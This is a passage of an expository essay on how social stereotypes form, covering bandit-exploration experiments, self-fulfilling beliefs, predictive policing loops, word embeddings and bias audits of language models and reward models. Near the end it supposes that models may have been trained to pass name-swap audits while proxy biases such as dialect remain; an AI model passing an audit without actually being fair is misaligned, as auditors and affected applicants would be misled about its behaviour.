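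The contrast is probably less sharp than those words suggest. Participants who made predictions had first read a false statement that research had found differences between the groups, and the models received the same prompt. People, too, described differences that mostly did not exist. The models' answers also varied much less than people's, and a classifier can easily separate two groups when each gives nearly the same answer every time, even if the two answers are close. Still, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the finding. It reports that models were more likely than people to identify patterns that did not exist, whatever persona the prompt assigned.

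## How too little exploration creates group differences that are not there

Representativeness enlarges real differences between groups, so it cannot explain why people believe in differences that do not exist. These false beliefs may arise because people choose whom to deal with. A manager who has a good experience with one group may keep hiring from it and never find out that the other groups are just as good. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths argue that this is enough to produce a false stereotype, even in someone with no dislike of any group and no failure of memory or attention.

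### The multi-armed bandit

Computer scientists study choices like the manager's with a problem called the multi-armed bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at unknown rates and wants to win as much as possible. Trying an unfamiliar machine is exploration, and returning to the one that has paid best so far is exploitation. Exploration provides information, but each try uses a turn that the gambler could have taken on the machine that currently looks best.

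In the version by Bai and colleagues, four social groups replace the machines, and help replaces the payout. In each of 40 rounds, a simulated person asks one member of one group for help. Members of all four groups help 90% of the time, but the person does not know this.

The simulated person chooses by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that works well on bandit problems. The person's belief about a group is a spread of possible rates of helping, some more probable than others. At the start, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable for every group, so the expected rate is 0.50. In each round, the person draws one rate at random from the belief about each group and asks the group with the highest draw. Bayes's theorem then updates the belief about that group:

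expected rate = (times helped + 1) / (times asked + 2)

Suppose the first draw happens to favour the Tufas, and a Tufa helps. The expected rate for Tufas rises from 0.50 to 2/3, or 0.67. If the next request also goes to a Tufa and succeeds, it rises to 3/4, or 0.75. The other three groups stay at 0.50 because the person has learned nothing about them.

| Successes in a row with Tufas | Expected rate for Tufas | Expected rate for each other group | Chance of asking a Tufa next |
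|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 79% |

Bad luck has the opposite effect. If the first Tufa refuses, the expected rate falls to 0.33 and the chance of asking a Tufa next falls to 10%. The person may then avoid Tufas for a long time and miss the evidence that would correct the mistake, whereas someone who overrates a group will keep dealing with it and soon discover the error. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot-stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. Bai and colleagues point out that it could explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

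In 50 simulated games, the person usually settled on one group and rated it above the rest. When a program picked the groups at random, the person's estimates for all four were similar and more accurate. When the groups did differ, helping 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the time, Thompson sampling found the best one and estimated most of the rates well.

When all the groups are equal, settling on one does not lower the simulated person's score. Any way of choosing brings help in 36 of the 40 rounds on average, so the person cannot tell from the score that their beliefs are wrong. The harm falls on the groups that the person passes over.

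The result depends on what the person expects at the start. An expected rate of 0.50 is too low for all four groups, and experience corrects it only for the groups the person asks. Someone who began by expecting 0.90 from every group would have much less to correct, although an early refusal could still discourage them from asking a group again. An expectation of 0.50 based on no experience is also closer to "don't know" than to a stereotype. Experiments are needed to find out whether people treat it as ignorance or as a real difference.

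### People in Toma City

Bai and colleagues turned the simulation into an online game set in the fictional Toma City and ran two experiments with 2,404 people in total. Participants chose helpers for a small business from four invented groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, and earned one cent whenever a helper succeeded. In the main conditions of the first experiment, every group succeeded 90% of the time. Some participants chose their own helpers, while others met ten people from each group in an order set by the program.

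Participants who chose for themselves picked the group they thought best 22 times on average and the group they thought worst only five times. Afterwards, they estimated that the four groups would succeed 86, 67, 57 and 42 times out of 100. Participants who met helpers at random estimated 93, 88, 83 and 76. Some of the gap arises because the researchers ranked each participant's groups before averaging, which makes even random errors look like a difference. Comparing the two conditions accounts for this. The gap was 17 points among participants who met helpers at random and 44 among those who chose for themselves.

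The second experiment was five times as large and found a smaller effect. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates was 32 points with free choice and 22 with random meetings.

In that experiment, some participants watched a replay of another participant's choices and results instead of choosing for themselves. Their estimates spread out slightly more than those of people who had chosen, so a lopsided sample seems to matter more than a sense of control. Others saw the same sequence of choices with the successes and failures in a different order. The gap between their estimates was 32 points, the same as with free choice, so much of the effect may come from seeing a lot of one group and little of the others. People who watched the sharing game also became biased towards the group they saw chosen more often.

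This account explains how one person can acquire a false belief about a group but, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, not why a whole society would share it. Participants favoured different groups depending on their early luck. A shared stereotype would need something more, such as people copying one another or starting from the same unequal conditions.

### Warmth and competence

Real stereotypes are usually more specific than "good" or "bad". People may think of one group as capable but cold and another as kind but incompetent. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) changed the game to test whether exploration could produce such beliefs. The mayor of Toma City now asked 1,310 participants to recommend people for 20 jobs. Doctors' jobs and similar ones called for both competence and warmth, lawyers' jobs for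 competence, childcare jobs for warmth, and janitors' jobs for neither. Again, everyone had a 90% chance of success in every job.

Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit, because the best choice may depend on the situation as well as the option. Someone who has seen a Reku do well as a custodian can infer that Rekus would do well in similar jobs. Participants did this, giving Rekus jobs as cashiers and dishwashers though they had never seen a Reku do either.

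Participants who made their own hiring decisions sorted the groups into more separate kinds of work than people who watched the mayor hire at random, and rated the groups as more different in trustworthiness and competence. One participant hired mostly Aimas for jobs like medicine, Tufas for jobs like law, Wekis for care work and Rekus for cleaning. This participant later rated the Aimas as warm and competent, the Tufas as competent but cold, the Wekis as warm but incompetent, and the Rekus as neither. This case is unusually tidy, and Bai and colleagues report that participants varied a great deal.

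The study shows that a group can acquire the reputation of the jobs it happens to get, even when its members would have done equally well in any other job. It does not show that people would think of groups in terms of warmth and competence unprompted, because the researchers chose jobs that differed in these two qualities and then asked about them.

A further experiment with 807 people tested whether it would help if people had less to lose by exploring. One version paid a bonus for diverse hires, another lowered everyone's chance of success, and a third made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time. All three made hiring more even across the groups, by 0.32 to 0.40 on the researchers' measure, compared with a difference of 0.48 between free choice and random hiring in the first experiment. The effects on beliefs were in the same direction but less certain.

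### Language models as hiring consultants

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave the hiring game to language models. Each model recommended someone for one vacancy at a time and saw the result before the next. Nobody retrained the models during the game. Each model saw the earlier rounds as text, so any stereotype it formed would disappear when the game ended unless someone saved the record.

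The researchers ran 30 games for each model and way of asking, and measured how far each group ended up in its own kind of work. To calculate their stratification index, take the shares *p* of a group's hires that went to each of the four types of job, and compute the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy measures how evenly the hires are spread. It is 2 for a group spread equally over the four types, 1 for a group split evenly between two of them, and 0 for a group confined to one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy, so it runs from 0 for no segregation to 2 for complete segregation.

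| Who made the decisions | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answered | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, and ten jobs seldom fall evenly into four types. If each group had one main type of job and its other hires were spread evenly over the remaining three, the human score would mean that about 76% of a group's hires went to its main type. The average for the frontier models would mean about 90%, and o3's score about 98%.

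If these associations came from the models' training data, the same group should have ended up in the same jobs in every game. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing each group's jobs across games, using a measure that is zero when the pattern never changes and rises towards one as it becomes less consistent. Most models scored between 0.45 and 0.61, and people scored 0.47. The researchers conclude that the models learned most of their biases afresh from the results of each game.

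That conclusion is sound for most of the models but weaker for the ones that segregated most. If o3 had paired groups with job types at random in each game, its near-total segregation would have produced a score of about 0.7. Its actual score was 0.48, so some pairings must have recurred. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered directly. The instructions list the four groups and the four job types in fixed orders, so a model could have matched the first group with the first job type, the second with the second, and so on. That would still be unfair hiring, but it would not be a stereotype learned from experience.

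### Newer models and a standard test of bias

Within each model family, newer and larger models segregated more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, whereas weaker ones choose more haphazardly. On this account, a better model is more likely to recommend a third Aima doctor after the last two succeeded.

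However, a low score on the index does not show that the older models were fair, because it could also come from a fixed preference for one group in every job. The index measures how a group's hires are spread over types of job, not how many hires the group gets. If an employer gave every vacancy to a Tufa, the Tufas would be spread perfectly evenly and would contribute zero to the index.

The trend is the opposite of the one on BBQ, a widely used benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different social groups. Newer models generally do better on BBQ, and Wu and colleagues found that models with better BBQ scores segregated more in the hiring game. More capable models may be better both at recognising a test question about prejudice and at finding patterns in a list of results, so this doesn't mean that removing familiar stereotypes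 causes new ones. But the finding shows that a good score on single questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave over a series of decisions.

### What reduced the segregation

Wu and colleagues tried to make the models explore more. Asking them to reason before each answer lowered the index for most models, but often by too little to be statistically significant. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes outputs more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. It lowered the index for Qwen 2.5 72B, but only to 0.91.

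The pattern also appeared when models placed refugees in Canadian cities (an average of 1.13) and assigned conscripts to military branches (an average of 1.26). Neither task used a points system, so the models were not just responding to the language of a game.

Making success rare helped more. When every candidate had only a 10% chance of success, early successes were less common and the models tried more groups. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first, though it stayed at 1.23 when it answered directly. Most jobs have higher success rates than that, so the researchers also used GPT-4o's estimates of realistic success rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% depending on the job. GPT-4o's index was then 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it, both well above the level of random assignment.

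Telling the models more about each person also helped, especially if the information seemed relevant. In the refugee task, adding both age and education lowered the average index by 0.70, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. This resembles the employer's rule, in which evidence about the individual reduces the weight given to the group. But the age and education of the imaginary refugees had no effect on their success. The models may have replaced one false pattern with another that the index for ethnic groups would not detect, such as a belief that graduates do better in the north.

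The most effective change was a bonus for variety. For each hire, the mayor offered 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* was the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. The first Tufa hired for a type of job would earn a bonus of 1, and the second would earn 1/2. Nearly every model then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would, though Gemini remained biased. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that they or the city valued equality, was much less effective.

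The bonus changed the task so that rotating the groups was the obvious way to earn more. Capable models followed this new incentive as closely as the old one, so they did not necessarily learn to explore. Wu and colleagues also note that rewarding variety can reduce the number of successful hires if groups really differ in something relevant, such as education.

### When exploration would have paid

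In most of these games, segregating the groups did not lower the success rate because everyone was equally good. Wu and colleagues also tested two models in a version where it could. Each group succeeded 90% of the time in its best type of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, the models identified the best group for a type of job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

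The test was hard because there were only ten vacancies of each type. Even an employer who tried every group equally often would see only two or three members of each group in each type of work, and would pick the best group about a third of the time. It is more telling that the models did no better with twice as many rounds. An employer who explored evenly would then have been right about 39% of the time, but the models' accuracy was still 26.2%.

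*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found a similar weakness in an easier task. In each of 50 rounds, a model delegated work to one of two other AI agents, one better than the other. A standard algorithm that gives extra credit to less familiar options came to favour the better agent but still tried the other occasionally. The language models typically committed to one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many of the 30 runs that agent was the worse one.

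Models can also keep choosing the same option when it is rarely rewarded. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two options each gave a reward about a quarter of the time. The models almost always began with the option called X. At the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. This complicates the finding that scarce success encourages exploration. The same persistence helped when one option was clearly better, and the models chose it at least 95% of the time.

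Neither experiment involved social groups, which suggests that the hiring result comes at least partly from a general habit of settling on an option early. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports, from a small set of controlled experiments, that models' existing associations with the names of the options can also bias their exploration, and warns that people could use this to manipulate them. The invented groups of Toma City largely avoid this bias. With real groups, a model would start with associations and might explore even less evenly.

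One weakness of the hiring game as a model of recruitment is that players are told only which village each candidate's ancestors came from and that jobs may require different skills. Someone asked to make as many good hires as possible could reasonably take this as a hint that villages matter. People segregated less in much the same game, so the hint can explain the gap between models and people only if it influenced the models more. Real employers also wait months to learn whether a hire worked out, while the models got this feedback at once. The models that Wu and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may behave differently.

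### When a belief makes itself true

In Toma City, the groups remain equal whatever anyone believes about them. Outside a game, people respond to how others treat them, so a false belief can become accurate, as Arrow pointed out. In 1993 Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed this idea into a model in which two groups with the same abilities end up with different skills.

In a simple version, a job is worth 100 to a worker, and the cost of training for it is spread evenly between 0 and 100 in both groups. Employers cannot see who has trained, so they give a test. Trained workers have a 20% chance of a clear pass, untrained workers have a 60% chance of a clear fail, and all other results are unclear. Employers accept workers who clearly pass and reject those who clearly fail. They accept workers with unclear results from a group only if they believe that at least half of those workers have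 trained.

| | Group whose unclear results employers accept | Group whose unclear results employers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 20% |
| Chance of the job without training | 40% | 0% |
| Average gain from training | 60 | 20 |
| Share of the group that trains | 60% | 20% |
| Share trained among unclear results | 75% | 33% |

Workers train if the gain exceeds the cost, so 60% of the first group train and 20% of the second. The last row shows that employers are right about both groups. Among people with unclear results, three quarters of those in the first group have trained, compared with only a third of those in the second. The groups differ only because employers treat them differently. If employers had started with the opposite beliefs, the groups' training rates would have been reversed.

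More exploration by a single employer would not solve this problem. A manager in Toma City who tried the neglected groups would discover that they were just as good, but an employer who tried some unclear candidates from the second group would find that most had not trained, which would confirm the belief. The belief would become false only if enough employers changed their standards for long enough that workers came to expect the new standards and trained. Coate and Loury showed that requiring employers to hire more people from the second group could backfire, because employers might lower the standard so far that training hardly improved a worker's chances.

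This is a possible mechanism, and the example does not show how much of any real gap it explains.

### Predictions that choose their own data

A prediction can also distort later evidence without changing the behaviour it predicts, by influencing where people look. Predictive policing systems use records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers record some of the crimes they come across, and those records can be used in the next prediction.

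Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. The police send out ten patrols a day, and each patrol records one crime wherever it goes. If they divide patrols in proportion to the records, six go to the first district and four to the second. The first district still has 60% of recorded crime, and the police never learn from the records that the districts are equal. If they send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the first district's share rises to 80% after ten days and 90% after thirty. As with the translation system that always writes "he", acting only on the most likely answer turns a modest difference into an extreme one, but here the exaggerated output also becomes data for the next prediction.

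The police could correct the error by comparing crimes per patrol, since each patrol finds one crime in either district. Danielle Ensign and colleagues, who analysed these loops in 2018, proposed a correction that also adjusts for how often police visit each place. This correction works only if some patrols still go to both districts. Crimes that victims report are less of a problem, because people can report them whether or not an officer is nearby.

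Evidence from actual policing is less clear than the arithmetic. In a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated that it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days when officers followed an algorithm's predictions and days when they followed a human analyst's. Brantingham had co-founded the company that sold the algorithm. The trial could not rule out a feedback loop, because the analysts also relied on police records.

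The evidence gap is even more complete in hiring and lending. Police may still hear of a crime in a place they did not patrol, but an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. The hot-stove effect arises in a learned system when engineers retrain it only on the people it accepted, because the data can show that it overrated some of them but not that it underrated those it rejected.

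Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes an analysis of 4 million job applications screened by an AI tool. For many job postings, the tool recommended white candidates at higher rates than Black and Asian candidates. In some cases, it also rejected the same person from several jobs more often than the researchers expected. If employers made mistakes independently, a person underrated by one might get a chance with another and prove the first one wrong. Repeated rejection by similar software removes some of those chances. The findings do not establish a feedback loop, though, which would require the software to learn from decisions it had influenced.

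## How models absorb group associations and why deleting the label does not remove them

A language model that played the hiring game in Toma City had read nothing about the Tufas beforehand. But a model that reads a job application from someone called Emily or Lakisha has already been trained on a lot of text containing those names, and that text affects what it predicts about the applicant.

### Learning a word from its neighbours

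Words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same other words. A word embedding uses this fact to represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words around it. Suppose a small collection of text gives these counts.

| Word | Times near "wedding" | Times near "salary" |
|---|---|---|
| Amy | 20 | 10 |
| John | 10 | 20 |
| home | 30 | 10 |
| office | 10 | 30 |

Each row can be drawn as an arrow on a graph. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Amy" has a cosine of 0.99 with "home" and 0.71 with "office", and for "John" the figures are reversed. The table does not record how often "Amy" appears near "home". The two words could have a high cosine without ever appearing in the same sentence, because the words around them are similar.

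Real embeddings compress far more counts. One widely used set, made with the GloVe method, was built from 840 billion words of web text. It gives each of 2.2 million words a list of 300 numbers, based on the words that occur within a ten-word window around it.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested whether these numbers contain the associations that psychologists find in people. Their Word Embedding Association Test begins with a score for each word:

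association = average cosine with one set of words − average cosine with another set

In the small example, the association of "Amy" with "office" rather than "home" is 0.71 − 0.99 = −0.28, and that of "John" is +0.28. The test then compares two sets of names, jobs or other words:

effect size = (average association of the first set − average association of the second set) / standard deviation of the association across all the words

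To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the program splits the same words into two sets in other ways and checks how often the difference is larger.

The test is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, the sorting task that Cao and Banaji used with Jonathan and Elizabeth. The table compares some published results for people with those for the embedding.

| Words compared | Associated with | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
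|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male and female names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths and arts | Male and female | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The magnitudes in the last two columns are not comparable, as Caliskan and colleagues stress, because one column describes variation among people and the other variation among words. The embedding's effect size also cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation in the formula grows with the gap between the sets. A score of 1.81 means that the male and female names separate almost completely, but the association could still be weak, since a small, consistent difference between the two sets of names would score just as high.

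Caliskan and colleagues found every human association they looked for, but they looked only for ones that psychologists had already documented. Their test also measures only relative differences. In the comparison of young and old people's names, both sets are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but the difference is larger for the young names. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) adds that studies of this kind usually rely on short word lists and often have no neutral words for comparison.

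The embedding also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women. (As with stereotype accuracy, little can be inferred from this about the size of the differences.) The same procedure produced both the fact that most nurses are women and the association of African American names with unpleasant words. Both are patterns in which words occur together, and the calculation does not distinguish knowledge from prejudice.

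### Whether people learn from language too

Caliskan and colleagues suggested that people might absorb associations from language in much the same way. They proposed treating this as the default explanation of prejudiced behaviour and ruling it out before considering more elaborate ones.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, used Implicit Association Test results from 657,335 people in 39 countries to measure how readily each person paired men with careers and women with family. They also measured this association in embeddings of the countries' main languages, which they built from Wikipedia and from film and television subtitles.

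People in countries whose language had a stronger association between gender and careers or family tended to show a stronger association themselves. The correlation was 0.48 with the Wikipedia embeddings and 0.50 with the subtitle embeddings, which covered 20 of the languages. When people stated how strongly they made this association, their answers had no reliable relationship with the language.

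Lewis and Lupyan then ran a preregistered study comparing British and American participants on 31 association tests, each contrasting two categories, such as lawyers and politicians or tall and short. Where an association was stronger in British English, it tended to be stronger in British participants too, though the correlation was only about 0.3.

These results fit the idea that people learn stereotypes from language, but Lewis and Lupyan acknowledge that the same results would appear if language merely reflected what people already think. They tried to separate the two possibilities by looking at features of language that change slowly. Speakers of languages with more job titles that differ by sex, like "waiter" and "waitress", had stronger associations (a correlation of 0.57). But speakers of languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish, did not differ reliably from speakers of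 languages without it. Grammatical gender is the more stable feature, so it should have been the better test, and this result counts against the idea that language causes the associations.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks for a study of 657,335 participants, because the analysis has only 25 data points, some of them for closely related languages such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. The 95% confidence interval for the Wikipedia correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.74. Countries also differed little. After adjustment for age and sex, their averages had a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the average score across all participants was 0.38. Language may help explain why the association is slightly stronger in some countries than in others, but this does little to explain why it is so common everywhere.

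### Changing the text a model learns from

Researchers can train a language model on edited text to see what changes, which nobody can do with children. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used another program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". In human-written text, the corresponding figures were 68% and 69%.

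The researchers then trained some of the smaller models further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, these models' "We are" sentences had 86% higher odds of being positive than their "They are" sentences, and their "They are" sentences had 82% higher odds of being negative. Afterwards, the figures were 361% and 550%.

Finally, they trained one small model, GPT-2, on edited versions of the posts. Removing half of the positive "We are" sentences, or half of the negative "They are" ones, made little difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced the biases to about their original level or lower. This is good evidence that the training text causes the bias, at least in small models. The measure is rough, because people often write "We are" to advertise a business or introduce themselves, which has little to do with hostility between groups.

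### What a model says and what it associates

After training a language model on text, companies train it further before release to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. A current model will usually reject the premise if asked whether men make better leaders. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) therefore distinguishes such overt statements from three places where bias may still appear: word associations, the text a model generates and the decisions it makes.

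The best-known test of word associations in these models comes from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Xuechunzi Bai, who also led the Toma City experiments, and three other researchers. The model is given a shuffled list of words, such as "salary" and "wedding", and has to write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. The score is the share of career words paired with Ben plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1. If Ben gets six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. A score of 1 fits the stereotype perfectly, 0 is neutral and −1 is the reverse of the stereotype.

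In one study, models that showed little bias when asked directly showed bias when tested indirectly on 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. A more recent study, *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), found a similar split in seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, tested in English and Spanish. None was biased when asked outright, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

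The term "implicit" comes from psychology and does not fit these associations perfectly. The human test measures response speed because people can control what they say, whereas the test for models uses the pairings the model states. *Could you be wrong* (2025) explains that the term applies partly because the model has to give the pairings and nothing else. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT to reconsider its pairings, it immediately pointed out the bias in them.

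The test also forces a choice, which can exaggerate a slight leaning, as it did with the Turkish doctor's sex. A model that gave Ben a 55% probability for each career word, and Julia 55% for each family word, would get the maximum score of 1 if it always wrote the more likely name. The score shows which way a model leans and how consistently, but it is poor evidence of how strongly.

The associations matter more if they predict decisions, and Bai and the other researchers found that they did, better than embeddings did. However, they measured this by putting the word task and a decision in the same prompt, so a model that has just paired Julia with "wedding" may be staying consistent with its own answer. The researchers also found that GPT-4 was less biased when judging one person alone than when comparing two, though it was still not neutral. An employer who asks a model to rank candidates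 may therefore see more bias than one who asks it to rate each candidate separately.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the same word task to four model families, with and without this reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had produced a consistent bias in the original study and ran each test 50 times.

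| Models | Average score, answering directly | Average score, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The comparison is cleaner for Claude than for OpenAI's models, because Claude Opus 4.1 is one model with a setting that turns reasoning on, while GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Llama had no such setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

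Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words like "cause" and "restore" to see whether reasoning had reduced reliance on word associations in general. Neither word is good or bad in itself, but people usually write about causing damage and restoring peace. The models paired words like "cause" with negative terms and words like "restore" with positive ones, and reasoning made no significant difference to this in any model family.

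Reasoning therefore seems to leave the associations in place but stop some models from acting on them when the subject is a recognisable stereotype. This would explain why the biggest reductions in bias concerned race and guilt, and gender and careers, which are famous examples of prejudice. Reasoning barely reduced bias about skin tone or weight, perhaps because words like "light" and "thin" have many other uses. If Apsel and Jones are right that models are applying values from their later training, the improvement may not extend to groups or situations that look less like a test of prejudice. Other studies have found that reasoning increases bias on some direct measures.

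### Bias in the models that grade answers

Developers often carry out that later training with a reward model, a second system that scores possible answers. They train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

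so only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. If the reward model tends to score stereotyped answers a little higher, the training meant to remove stereotypes could strengthen them.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models released by their developers, gathering most of the data between July and September 2024. The tests included BBQ, the benchmark of questions about people from different groups, and StereoSet, which offers a stereotyped sentence, one that goes against the stereotype, and an irrelevant one. The results depended heavily on the model. On BBQ, one model never preferred the answer that there was not enough information, while another nearly always did. On StereoSet, two models favoured the stereotyped sentences. Several others were about equally likely to choose any of the three, including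 the irrelevant one, which suggests that they were too weak to follow the text rather than fair.

Ultra, one of the two reward models that favoured stereotypes on StereoSet, was among the best on BBQ. BBQ questions have correct answers that a careful reader can find, while StereoSet only measures which sentence a model prefers. A reward model can apparently do well when there is a correct answer and still prefer the stereotype when there isn't one.

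Yang also added descriptions of a particular person's background to the prompts. This made two of the five reward models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely, while the other two changed little. The study did not train any language models with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the preference they would pass on.

### Changing only the name

Word tasks are far removed from hiring, which economists study more directly by sending employers applications that are identical except for the name. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements. Applicants with typically white names, such as Emily, were 50% more likely to get an interview than applicants with typically Black names, such as Lakisha. In a much larger experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, published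 in 2022, the gap was smaller, at about 2 percentage points.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method of the 2022 experiment to 14 language models, from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier models, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each. They found that the direction of the bias had reversed over successive generations of models. Only one model favoured white names, and it also favoured men's names. The significant gaps in favour of Black names ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the largest were at least as big as the gap among human employers. The models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women's names.

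An audit led by Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School found a similar result in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the models rated women and members of racial minorities higher than white men with the same materials, usually by a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers reworded the prompts or removed the interview transcripts. They suggest that developers may have overcorrected in later training, which is plausible, but neither audit could observe the training.

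These findings contradict the prediction that a model trained on biased text will make decisions with the same bias. They are compatible with the results on word associations, since a model can favour one group when pairing words and another when rating a CV. An employer therefore cannot tell from a word test alone whom a model will disadvantage.

The findings on dialect are less reassuring. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the writers who used African American English. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted those writers 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. Training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but had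 not removed the dialect penalty. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so recent systems may do better. Yang cites later research that found dialect bias in reward models as well.

Developers know that auditors swap names, and they may have trained their models to pass this test. Dialect is harder to guard against because it is a proxy, a feature that correlates with a group label and can stand in for it. An audit that changes only the name misses the effect of proxies such as dialect, address and employment history, because it keeps them the same for both applicants. Proxies could be one reason the Stanford analysis of real applications found that an AI tool recommended white candidates at higher rates for many jobs, although real applicants also differ in their qualifications.

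### A bias without a rule

In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2020) argues that there may be no line of code that contains a program's stereotype and could be removed. Her example uses nearest-neighbour classification, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. The program stores its training examples, finds the five most similar to each new case, and gives the new case whichever label most of those five have.

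Suppose the program has to predict whether people are good with computers, and the only feature is age. The ages below are invented.

| Age | 24 | 29 | 35 | 41 | 58 | 63 | 67 | 70 | 74 | 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good with computers? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

For a new person aged 68, the nearest five are aged 67, 70, 63, 74 and 58. Three of them are bad with computers, so the program predicts that the new person is too. It would give the opposite answer for someone aged 30. Its predictions fit the stereotype that older people are bad with computers, but its code only measures distances and counts votes, and the same code would sort skis from snowboards by length and width.

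Johnson calls a bias of this kind "truly implicit" and thinks people can have one too. She imagines three colleagues who all rush to help an elderly academic, Jan, join a video call. The first believes that old people are bad with computers. The second sincerely denies believing this, but may be reacting to Jan's resemblance to people she has helped before. The third has not thought about Jan's age, but he has noticed that Jan trusts Fox News, whose viewers tend to be old, and he associates trusting Fox News with being bad with computers.

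The example shows that biased output does not require a stored generalisation. It is a weaker reason to think that such biases are hard to detect, because anyone with access to the program could enter every age from 18 to 90 and see where the answer changes. Auditors test language models on the same principle, and they find biases without first locating them inside the model. The third colleague is a harder case, because an auditor who varied only Jan's age would find nothing.

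### When a postcode stands in for race

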